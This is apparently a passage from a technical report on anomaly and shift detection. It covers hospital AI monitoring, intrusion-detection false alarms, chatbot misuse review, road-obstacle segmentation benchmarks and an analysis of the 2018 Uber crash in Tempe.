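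An alarm from the Detectron can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that if an alarm leads a hospital not to use a model, patients there may get worse care than patients elsewhere. No test without labels can detect every harmful shift. For example, if a virus mutates so that the same symptoms point to a different disease, the correct answers change, but the inputs may look the same.

### Tracking errors over time

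With labels, one can measure harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose an alarm for when the model's average loss, such as its error rate, has risen by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. From the old data they compute an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate. As new labels arrive, they keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the current one, and the alarm goes off when

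$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

If the original error rate is at most 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound passes 17.5%. Any shift that leaves the error rate below that level counts as benign.

This method can correct people's intuitions about which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn over them, and digits moved to one side. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate above the tolerance, although moving a digit seems the least serious of the three changes to a human reader.

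The bounds need care because a hospital will check them repeatedly. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the weeks are independent. The hospital could divide the 5% among all future tests, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. But the tenth test would then raise an alarm only if its p-value were below 0.00005, so the monitor would soon lose almost all its ability to detect shifts.

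A better solution treats monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose an error rate of up to 15% is acceptable. The monitor starts with £1 of imaginary money. After each labelled case, the balance is multiplied by 1.85 if the model was wrong and by 0.85 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the balance is not expected to grow. A game with no expected gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If the alarm is set at £20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if staff check the balance after every patient. If the error rate rises to 30% at the start of monitoring, the balance typically reaches £20 after about 42 labelled cases. At 25% it takes about 94. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern in theory, with an expected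 delay that depends inversely on how much the average loss has risen.

When the data keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a sudden failure. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its first 900 cases and in 50% of all later ones. The average doesn't pass 15% until about 129 cases after the change, by which time the model has made about 64 errors instead of the usual 13. Starting a fresh test at every step avoids this problem but gives up the lifetime guarantee. It guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps, where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability of each test.

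### Waiting for labels

All of this assumes that someone finds out whether the model was right. In medicine that can take days to months, and expert labels are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a small number of true labels with labels from another model. Suppose the monitored model's error rate is 12% when measured against the other model's labels on 1,500 cases without true labels. On 100 cases with true labels, its error rate is 20% against the true labels but 15% against the other model's. The other model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 17%. This estimate is unbiased even if the other model is poor, though a poor one makes the alarm slower.

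The new method was modestly faster than one that used only the true labels. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, each time step brought one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800, while a method without true labels never did. In another test, a language model began to get questions that it could not answer. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the labels-only method. The new method's delays were therefore about 160 and 220 steps, which would both be more than five months if each step were a day.

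Automation can also remove the source of the labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals then have no radiologist's report to compare with the system's, so the article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays reported as normal by the system.

### Monitoring in hospitals

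Few published cases show what such alarms achieve in daily use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider whose model selects chronic patients for follow-up by nurses. In mid-2023, a monitor of the model's inputs detected a shift in a blood value called LDH. Investigators traced it to a new test kit that laboratories had started using in March. The delay of a few months probably did little harm because the model schedules follow-up every six months to two years, but the same delay could be very harmful for a model that warns of sepsis.

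A detected shift can also be an improvement. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applied betting-based tests to clinical notes that were drafted by AI and then edited by staff at UCSF, a university hospital in San Francisco. Vendors often update such products without notice. The monitor detected an update after which staff had to restructure the notes or delete unnecessary text less often. It also produced a written description of the change, which the hospital's AI team found more useful than an alarm alone.

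When several hospitals use the same product, pooling their data can make a change at one of them harder to detect. In a simulation with breast cancer scans, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found that monitoring each site separately gave F1 scores 1.4% to 10.3% higher than monitoring them centrally.

Many hospitals do much less than this. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for shifts.

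The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far mostly recommended monitoring and asked for advice about it. In draft guidance from January 2025, it said that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Later that year it asked the public how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, but Covington's *FDA requests public comment on real world evaluation* (2025) notes that this request did not signal any proposed or final expectations. An FDA discussion paper (2026) also sought views on monitoring devices that use generative AI. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

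### One dangerous case among ten thousand

Even an ideal monitoring programme of this kind would miss a single dangerous case. Suppose a hospital compares 10,000 old scans with 10,000 new ones on 32 features, and one new scan is unlike anything the model has seen. That scan can change $F_{\text{new}}$ by at most 1/10,000, or 0.0001. With the Bonferroni correction, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm only when the gap reaches about 0.027. If the two batches otherwise matched perfectly, about 270 scans would have to move to one end of the scale to produce that gap.

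A classifier trained to tell old scans from new ones does no better. To detect a shift with 10,000 test scans, it needs about 80 more correct answers than the 5,000 expected from guessing, and recognising the one strange scan adds at most one. Smaller batches don't solve the problem either, even though one strange scan is a larger share of them. With ten images, the best methods in *Failing Loudly* detected only about a fifth of the shifts, although many of the shifts tested affected half or all of the images.

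Tracking errors has the same limit. The guarantees of Podkopaev and Ramdas require a loss with a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 1, a single case among 10,000 can raise the average loss by at most 0.0001, whether the error leads to a needless follow-up scan or a death. The label that reveals an error arrives only after the model has made it, so the monitor can't help the first patient. If many similar cases follow, it may lead the hospital to withdraw the model before most of the harm occurs.

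## Network intrusion: why rare events swamp a detector with false alarms

A detector that scores each event separately can catch a single dangerous case, unlike a test on a batch of hospital scans. But if dangerous events are very rare, even a tiny false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones, because it applies to an enormous number of harmless events. Much of the evidence about this problem comes from network security teams, who have dealt with it for decades.

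### From recall to precision

Suppose a detector checks $N$ events, and a share $b$ of them (the base rate) are attacks. If its recall is $r$ and its false alarm rate is $f$, it raises $rbN$ true alarms and $f(1-b)N$ false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision. $N$ cancels out, which leaves Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

The ratio of true to false alarms is easier to work with:

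$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

The first factor depends on the detector and the second on how common attacks are. With 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, the first factor is 80. If one event in ten is an attack, there are about nine true alarms for every false one. If one event in a million is an attack, the same detector raises 12,500 false alarms for every true one. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how common attacks are.

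In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attacks occur each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an attack. If a detector flags all 20 of these records and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, it raises about ten false alarms a day, which is about a third of all its alarms.

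The share of alarms that are true depends much more on the false alarm rate than on recall. At 70% recall, 58% of alarms are still true, but if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, at most 2% are. Axelsson expected that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. All the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for the patterns of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement. But his base rate was a guess, and he conceded that an intruder using a stolen account might leave traces in far more than ten records, which would give a detector more chances to catch the intrusion.

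Later measurements look no better. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility, the team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. One monitoring tool raised 115 million alerts in about four years, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. On the day someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of the tool's 24,921 alerts was about the mining.

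Most of the other alerts were not errors in the ordinary sense. Yang and colleagues attributed 27% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 to failed attacks and at least 49% to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had an innocent explanation. For example, companies the centre had hired to probe its defences set off 2.7 million alerts. A more accurate detector of probing would flag their probes too, because dismissing them requires information about the contract.

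### Why rules kept the main role

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal about network anomaly detection, but operators still relied mainly on signatures. To explain this, Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things for which it has no examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic, so it has to assume that its examples cover everything normal and that anything else is suspicious. Real networks don't satisfy this "closed world" assumption.

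Network traffic also varies enormously, even at a single site, so new but harmless activity constantly adds to the false alarms. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a bad recommendation from a bookshop does little harm. An anomaly detector only flags activity as unusual, so an analyst still has to work out what happened and whether it matters under local policy. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They also thought most evaluations were weak, partly because organisations rarely share real traffic. They still supported using machine learning, but recommended aiming it at a narrow, well-understood kind of attack.

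Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Sommer and Paxson. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), operations centres often use machine learning to classify, rank or group alerts that detection rules have already raised. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe one such system, which imitates analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate serious ones. Sommer and Paxson expected machine learning to do well at this sort of task, because it involves recognising alerts that resemble earlier ones. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes language model agents for the same job, warns that purely statistical triage can be brittle on new patterns.

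Out-of-distribution detectors for network traffic still fall far short of Axelsson's requirement. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) tested several at rejection rates of 10% to 30% in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*. They were classifying traffic rather than looking for attacks, so rejecting this much may be acceptable. But at Axelsson's site, rejecting 10% of log records would raise 100,000 alarms a day.

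In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rarity is a sign of danger. They used eight sets of labelled alerts, seven from simulated networks and one from a company's network with a simulated attack. A score that treated rare types of alert as more suspicious had a mean AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Ranking alerts by the severity level of the rule that triggered them reached 0.72, and counting how many different rules had fired for the same machine at around the same time reached 0.87.

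The average somewhat understates how well rarity identifies attacks. In the three datasets where it did worst, attacks caused between 31% and 98% of all alerts, so the attack alerts weren't rare. But its results also varied widely when attacks caused few of the alerts. The AUROC was 0.99 on the dataset with the smallest share of attack alerts and 0.40 on the one with the next smallest. A security team could not easily predict which result it would get. Attackers can also avoid looking rare by using a system's own legitimate commands, and *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) notes that ranking by event frequency is poorly suited to such attackers.

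This evidence suggests that anomaly scores work better as one signal among several than as the main alarm. However, most of it comes from research systems and open-source tools, and commercial products may rely more on anomaly detection.

### A hundred million conversations

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that monitor their models for misuse. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and 100 of these are dangerous. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 80 dangerous conversations and about a million harmless ones. If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm and works eight hours a day, the company needs about 2,100 reviewers, and each of them sees a real case about once a month.

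The false alarm rate would have to be below one in a million for half of the alarms to be real at the same recall. A single detector is unlikely to achieve that, so the company adds a second check that examines only flagged conversations. This check has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
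| After the first check | 80 | about 1,000,000 | 0.008% | about 2,100 |
| After the second check | 72 | about 10,000 | 0.7% | 21 |

The second check removes 99% of the work but misses eight real cases. A third check with the same error rates would leave about 65 real cases and 100 false alarms.

These figures assume that the checks make independent errors. For harmless conversations, this means that

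$$P(\text{second alarm} \mid \text{first alarm, harmless}) = P(\text{second alarm} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

In practice, a harmless conversation that the first check flags is usually more likely than other harmless conversations to be flagged by the second. The first check's false alarms will include conversations with crime novelists, toxicology students and security researchers, and perhaps with many people writing in languages that are rare in the training data. If the second check reads the same text and was trained on similar examples, it will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose it flags a quarter of the first check's false alarms, instead of the 1% it would flag if the two checks' errors were independent. Then 250,000 false alarms remain, and the company needs about 520 reviewers instead of 21.

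The same overlap helps with dangerous conversations, because a second check that tends to recognise the cases the first one recognised may keep 78 of the 80 instead of 72. But the 20 that the first check missed remain undetected. Letting the second check read every conversation would help only if it misses different cases from the first, and a skilled attacker will try to write something that gets past both.

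Errors become more independent when the checks use different evidence. If the first check uses the conversation, for example, the second could use the account's history or what the user did with the answer. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model found all 592 known attacks with two false positives, but the 592 would not include an attack that raised no alert and that nobody discovered.

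### How people respond to frequent alarms

Alarm fatigue can make people ignore even true alarms. Before the data breach at the US retailer Target, its operations centre did not act on alerts from security tools. Axelsson guessed that most operators would lose faith in a system once half of its alarms were false, but he knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who review them. Volunteers, many of them students, reviewed 50 alarms, each about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Half of the alarms were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. The second group took 40% longer. On average, 42% of the alarms they escalated were true, compared with 80% in the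 first group. They also escalated 69% of the true alarms, compared with 78%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The base rate alone can explain the drop in precision, so the drop is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than the extra time is. Someone who escalates 78% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, without judging any alarm differently. A session of less than an hour also can't show what months of false alarms do to people. Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which rarity did make people miss a larger share of malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

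In other experiments they review, participants who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it at about those rates, which suggests that people match their response rate to an alarm's reliability. If this held at Axelsson's 2%, and staff couldn't tell which alarms were real, they would follow up on only one real attack in 50. Lower precision would then mean less attention for each true alarm as well as more false alarms.

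Hospitals provide real-world evidence. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that devices in adult intensive care raise about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% require no action. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021), between 86% and 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors are false, and staff sometimes ignore them or turn them off. The FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

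However, people don't always treat all alarms alike. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a study in which researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were critical. Nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average, but half of all alarms went unanswered for more than ten minutes. Nurses also responded more slowly towards the end of the working day. They evidently had some way to tell which alarms were urgent, perhaps from the type of alarm or from knowing the patient. An analyst with a queue of novelty scores has much less information for making that judgement. The semantic gap therefore matters for alarm fatigue too, because people can cope with many false alarms if they can quickly recognise the real ones.

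### What the remedies give up

Grouping alarms is one way to provide this context. A failed login means little by itself, but together with a new user account and a large upload from the same machine within an hour, it looks like an attack. Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts by combining five simple scores, including severity, rarity and the number of different rules that had fired, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.92. In the dataset with the smallest share of attack alerts (44 of 9,186), the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 if ranked by severity alone. About 95% of the alerts in that top 10% were still false.

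Grouping delays the ranking, because the best version also uses alerts that arrive after the one it is ranking. With a one-hour window, the delay is half an hour. When the scores used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75. An attacker who knows about the method can spread an attack over several days, although a single step often sets off several rules at once.

The most common remedy is to narrow the rule. If a backup program keeps setting off an alarm, an analyst adds an exclusion for it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked these exclusions over nine years in a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection covering an attack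 technique. Of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location, 64% would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker chose the right filename. Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it, but together they leave gaps that nobody is responsible for closing.

Staff can find some of these gaps by reviewing a random sample of events that raised no alarm, or of alarms that a later check dismissed. Reviewing dismissed alarms is much more productive. In the chatbot example, the second check dismisses about 990,000 conversations a day, eight of which are dangerous. Staff who reviewed 10,000 of these a day would find a dangerous one about every 12 days. If they instead drew the 10,000 from all conversations that never reached a human, they would find one about once a year. But reviewing dismissed alarms can't reveal anything that the first check missed. Both kinds of audit also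 take reviewers away from live alarms and make them read more private conversations.

It may also be wrong to aim for high precision in the first place. As *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out, a missed attack and a needless investigation have different costs. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ is the harm that a review would prevent in that case and $c$ is the cost of the review, then the review is worthwhile when

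$$pL > c.$$

Suppose each review of a chatbot conversation costs $1. Reviewing all the first check's alarms costs about $1 million a day and finds 80 dangerous conversations, or one for every $12,500. If each of these would otherwise cause $1 million of harm, the reviews are well worth the money even though 99.99% of the alarms are false. Adding the second check might then be a mistake. It saves about 990,000 reviews a day but misses eight of the dangerous conversations, so it is worth using only if the harm per conversation is below about $124,000.

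This calculation assumes that the company can hire 2,100 reviewers and that they stay alert through weeks without a real case. It also requires an estimate of $L$, which a cost-based threshold makes explicit but doesn't provide. A bank can calculate $L$ for credit card fraud from past losses, but nobody knows $L$ to within a factor of a thousand for a catastrophe that has never happened. A high enough guess would justify reading every conversation.

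### Estimating recall when attacks are rare

The chatbot example assumed a recall of 80%. The false alarm rate is easy to measure because almost every event is harmless, but measuring recall requires a collection of real attacks. The supercomputing centre had only 11 successful attacks in the period covered by its alert data. Network alerts detected seven of them, a recall of 64%, but with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 89%.

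Even this estimate is probably too high, because it includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered. Account owners reported two of the four that the alerts missed, and other people or tools found the other two. The stealthiest attacks are the most likely to be missing from the estimate.

The problem gets worse for rarer events. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99% of some kind of catastrophe, one would need to see it catch 299 in a row. Catching five out of five would show, at the same confidence, only that recall is above about 55%. Without any real cases, one cannot estimate recall from experience.

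Security teams can instead plant attacks and count how many the staff detect. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for doing this in an operations centre, which tests the analysts as well as the detector. Testers can plant hundreds of attacks, but this measures recall only for attacks they thought of. In a large US evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, signature detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch such attacks, but their recall on unforeseen attacks is just as hard to measure, because testers can plant only attacks that somebody has foreseen.

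## Unexpected obstacles on the road

A self-driving car faces the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms as a security team, but it has seconds to act instead of hours. Its cameras may show a mattress that fell off a lorry, a deer, or something else that never appeared in its training data. The car also has to locate the object, because a mattress on the pavement matters much less than one in the lane ahead.

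Detectors for this purpose usually build on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person. Many of these networks are trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 standard classes. The network has to give the mattress one of those labels, and if it labels the mattress "road", the car may plan to drive over it. Anomaly segmentation therefore gives each pixel a detector score and marks the pixels that seem to belong to no known class.

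*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes anomaly segmentation, which marks unfamiliar kinds of objects, from obstacle segmentation, which marks anything on the road that a car should not drive over, whether familiar or not. Obstacle segmentation is closer to what a car needs, and it doesn't require deciding whether a rickshaw counts as a car.

### From single pixels to whole regions

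The simplest method computes the classifier's confidence separately for each pixel. But confidence is also low wherever two known classes are hard to tell apart. The maximum logit score avoids some of these false alarms. If $f_c(z)$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $z$, the score is

$$S(z) = -\max_c f_c(z).$$

Suppose a pixel on a large van has logits of 9 for both "car" and "truck" and 0 for the other 17 classes, while a pixel on the mattress has 4 for "road" and 0 for the rest. The network's confidence is 50% on the van and 75% on the mattress, so a detector based on confidence rates the van as more anomalous. The maximum logit score is the negative of the largest logit, so it is −9 for the van and −4 for the mattress, and the higher score correctly marks the mattress as more anomalous. Like the energy score, the maximum logit score works only because networks tend to produce larger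 logits for familiar things.

Image resynthesis looks for mistakes in the labels instead. A generative network creates a street scene from the label map alone. If the mattress is labeled "road", the generated scene will probably show bare asphalt there. Another network, trained to pick out meaningful differences, then compares the generated scene with the photograph and scores each pixel. A variant for obstacles, called road inpainting, regenerates the road patch by patch and checks whether the result matches the photograph.

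A third approach applies outlier exposure to pixels. Chan and colleagues tested a version called maximised entropy, which retrains the segmentation network on street scenes and everyday photographs that contain none of the Cityscapes classes. The detector score is the entropy of the network's prediction at each pixel. Retraining lowered the network's segmentation accuracy on ordinary street scenes only from 90.3% to 89.3%. Later methods cut objects out of photographs and paste them into street scenes, so that the training images show strange objects surrounded by road. One risk is that the network learns to detect signs of pasting, such as sharp edges or mismatched lighting, which a real mattress would not have.

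Newer segmentation networks divide the image into regions before they name them. Each proposed region $i$, called a mask, covers pixel $z$ to a degree $m_i(z)$ between 0 and 1 and belongs to class $c$ with probability $p_i(c)$. A detector can then flag whatever no known class claims:

$$S(z) = 1 - \max_c \sum_i p_i(c)\,m_i(z).$$

On ordinary asphalt, a mask that is 99% likely to be road might cover the pixel to a degree of 0.98, which gives a score of 0.03. On the mattress, the road mask might barely apply, and the best remaining match might be a mask with a coverage of 0.4 and a 30% probability of being a car, which gives a score of 0.88. Unlike softmax probabilities, these matches can all be weak at once, so the network can indicate that a pixel fits no known class. Working with regions also reduces false alarms along the edges of objects.

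### Pixel scores and missed objects

Researchers compare these methods on a few public benchmarks. Lost and Found has 1,203 test images of small obstacles on German streets, but only nine types of object, and many images are nearly identical frames from the same video. It also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Fishyscapes relabels some of these images and adds street scenes with artificially inserted objects. StreetHazards uses simulated streets, so strange objects are easy to add, but the results are less certain to carry over to real streets.

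Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan to get more variety from real photographs. One part has 100 images from the web with 26 types of anomaly, mostly animals and unusual vehicles. The other has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them in snow or at night. The labels are private so that nobody can tune a detector to them.

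The main pixel-level metric is the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), also called average precision. It is roughly the mean precision of the flagged pixels as the threshold drops and recall rises from 0 to 100%. Random guessing gives an AuPRC equal to the base rate of anomalous pixels, which is about 0.3% of the road pixels in the obstacle images. The benchmarks also report FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class.

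Both metrics can hide a missed object, because objects that cover more pixels count for more. The obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, and a distant object covers few pixels even if it is big enough to wreck a car. Suppose a test contains one obstacle of the largest size and 100 of the smallest. A detector that finds only the large one catches 97.7% of all obstacle pixels but misses 100 of the 101 obstacles.

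Object-level metrics count each connected region once, whatever its size. For a true region $k$, let $\hat{K}$ be all the predicted regions that touch it and $A$ the pixels of other true anomalies. The overlap is

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}) \setminus A|}.$$

If an obstacle has 100 pixels and the detector marks 80 of them plus 60 pixels of bare road, the overlap is 80/160, or 0.5. Leaving out $A$ avoids penalizing a detector for marking two neighbouring obstacles as one, which makes sense because the car has to avoid both. An obstacle counts as found if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and the benchmark averages results over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

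The table gives results from 2021 on the 388 obstacles, with the most lenient limit of 0.25.

| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Obstacles missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.9% | 13.1% | 293 | 1,101 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2% | 4.7% | 286 | 743 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 79 | 580 |
| SynBoost (resynthesis plus uncertainty) | 70.3% | 3.1% | 133 | 352 |
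| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 |

Road inpainting missed the fewest obstacles but has by far the worst FPR95 in the table, so a team that chose its detector by FPR95 would have rejected it first. Maximised entropy has an excellent FPR95 but missed 35% of the obstacles. It also marked nearly one false region for every two images. At ten images a second, that would be between four and five false regions a second. However, many would be the same patch of road seen again, and the test scenes are harder than most driving.

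Some false alarms come from covariate shift. Cracks and leaves can look like obstacles, and a wet or gravel road can look unfamiliar. The confidence score had an AuPRC of 69% on dark asphalt after rain but 2% where the sun reflected off a wet road. Unknown objects that resemble known ones are also hard to detect. On the web photographs, maximised entropy had an AuPRC of 92% for animals and 79% for unusual vehicles.

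The detectors were slow as well. On the graphics card used for the tests, Mahalanobis distance took 64 seconds per image. Maximised entropy took about one second, and a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in that time.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Pixel-level scores have since risen a great deal. In the 2021 tests on the Lost and Found images in Fishyscapes, the confidence score had an AuPRC of 5.6%, and SynBoost, the best method tested, had 64.9%. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AuPRC of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 0.06%. It builds on a 2023 detector that had reached an AuPRC of 70.6%.

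Several recent systems use foundation models, large networks already trained on very broad data. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added knowledge from a model of images and text to Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based detector, and raised its AuPRC on the same images from 46.0% to 69.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used CLIP without retraining the segmentation network, and a version with extra prompts for out-of-distribution objects reached 75.0%. On the web photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan, the method's AuPRC was 92.8% and its FPR95 2.9%, compared with 85.5% and 15.0% for maximised entropy in 2021. But an earlier mask-based detector without CLIP had done about as well there, so most of that gain came from the masks.

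Detectors have improved less at outlining whole objects. In the web photographs, the average overlap with true anomalies was 49% for maximised entropy and 60% for Mask2Anomaly, though the newest systems do somewhat better.

Using video also helps. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), which adapts a foundation model called SAM 2, points out that an anomaly in one frame will probably appear in the next frames too. A detector can therefore ignore a mark that appears in only one frame. However, waiting for more frames delays detection. Five frames at ten frames a second take half a second, and a sun reflection can easily last that long.

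The score of 93.1% is impressive, but the test is narrow. The Fishyscapes validation set has 100 real images with 165 objects of seven types, all in clear weather in Germany. Like the pretrained image classifiers, foundation models have probably seen many of the supposedly unknown objects in training, though this is not a drawback if the car only has to avoid an object such as a mattress. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real roads.

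### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software interpreted her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
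|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
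| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it gave her no warning. She had been looking down and, according to her phone records, streaming a television show.

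After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, stopping from 44 mph within those limits takes about 41 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. The first detection came more than twice that long before the impact, which left enough time to stop. Even braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

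A better anomaly detector would probably not have saved the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software labelled her an unknown object several times, which is all the information an anomaly alarm could have added. But its response to that label was badly designed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. A safer rule would have kept her tracking history whatever the label, and treated an unknown object moving towards the lane as a reason to slow down. Uber later changed the software to keep tracking histories when a label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

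Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was controlling the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands if they conflicted with the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

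### Phantom obstacles, fallbacks and other sensors

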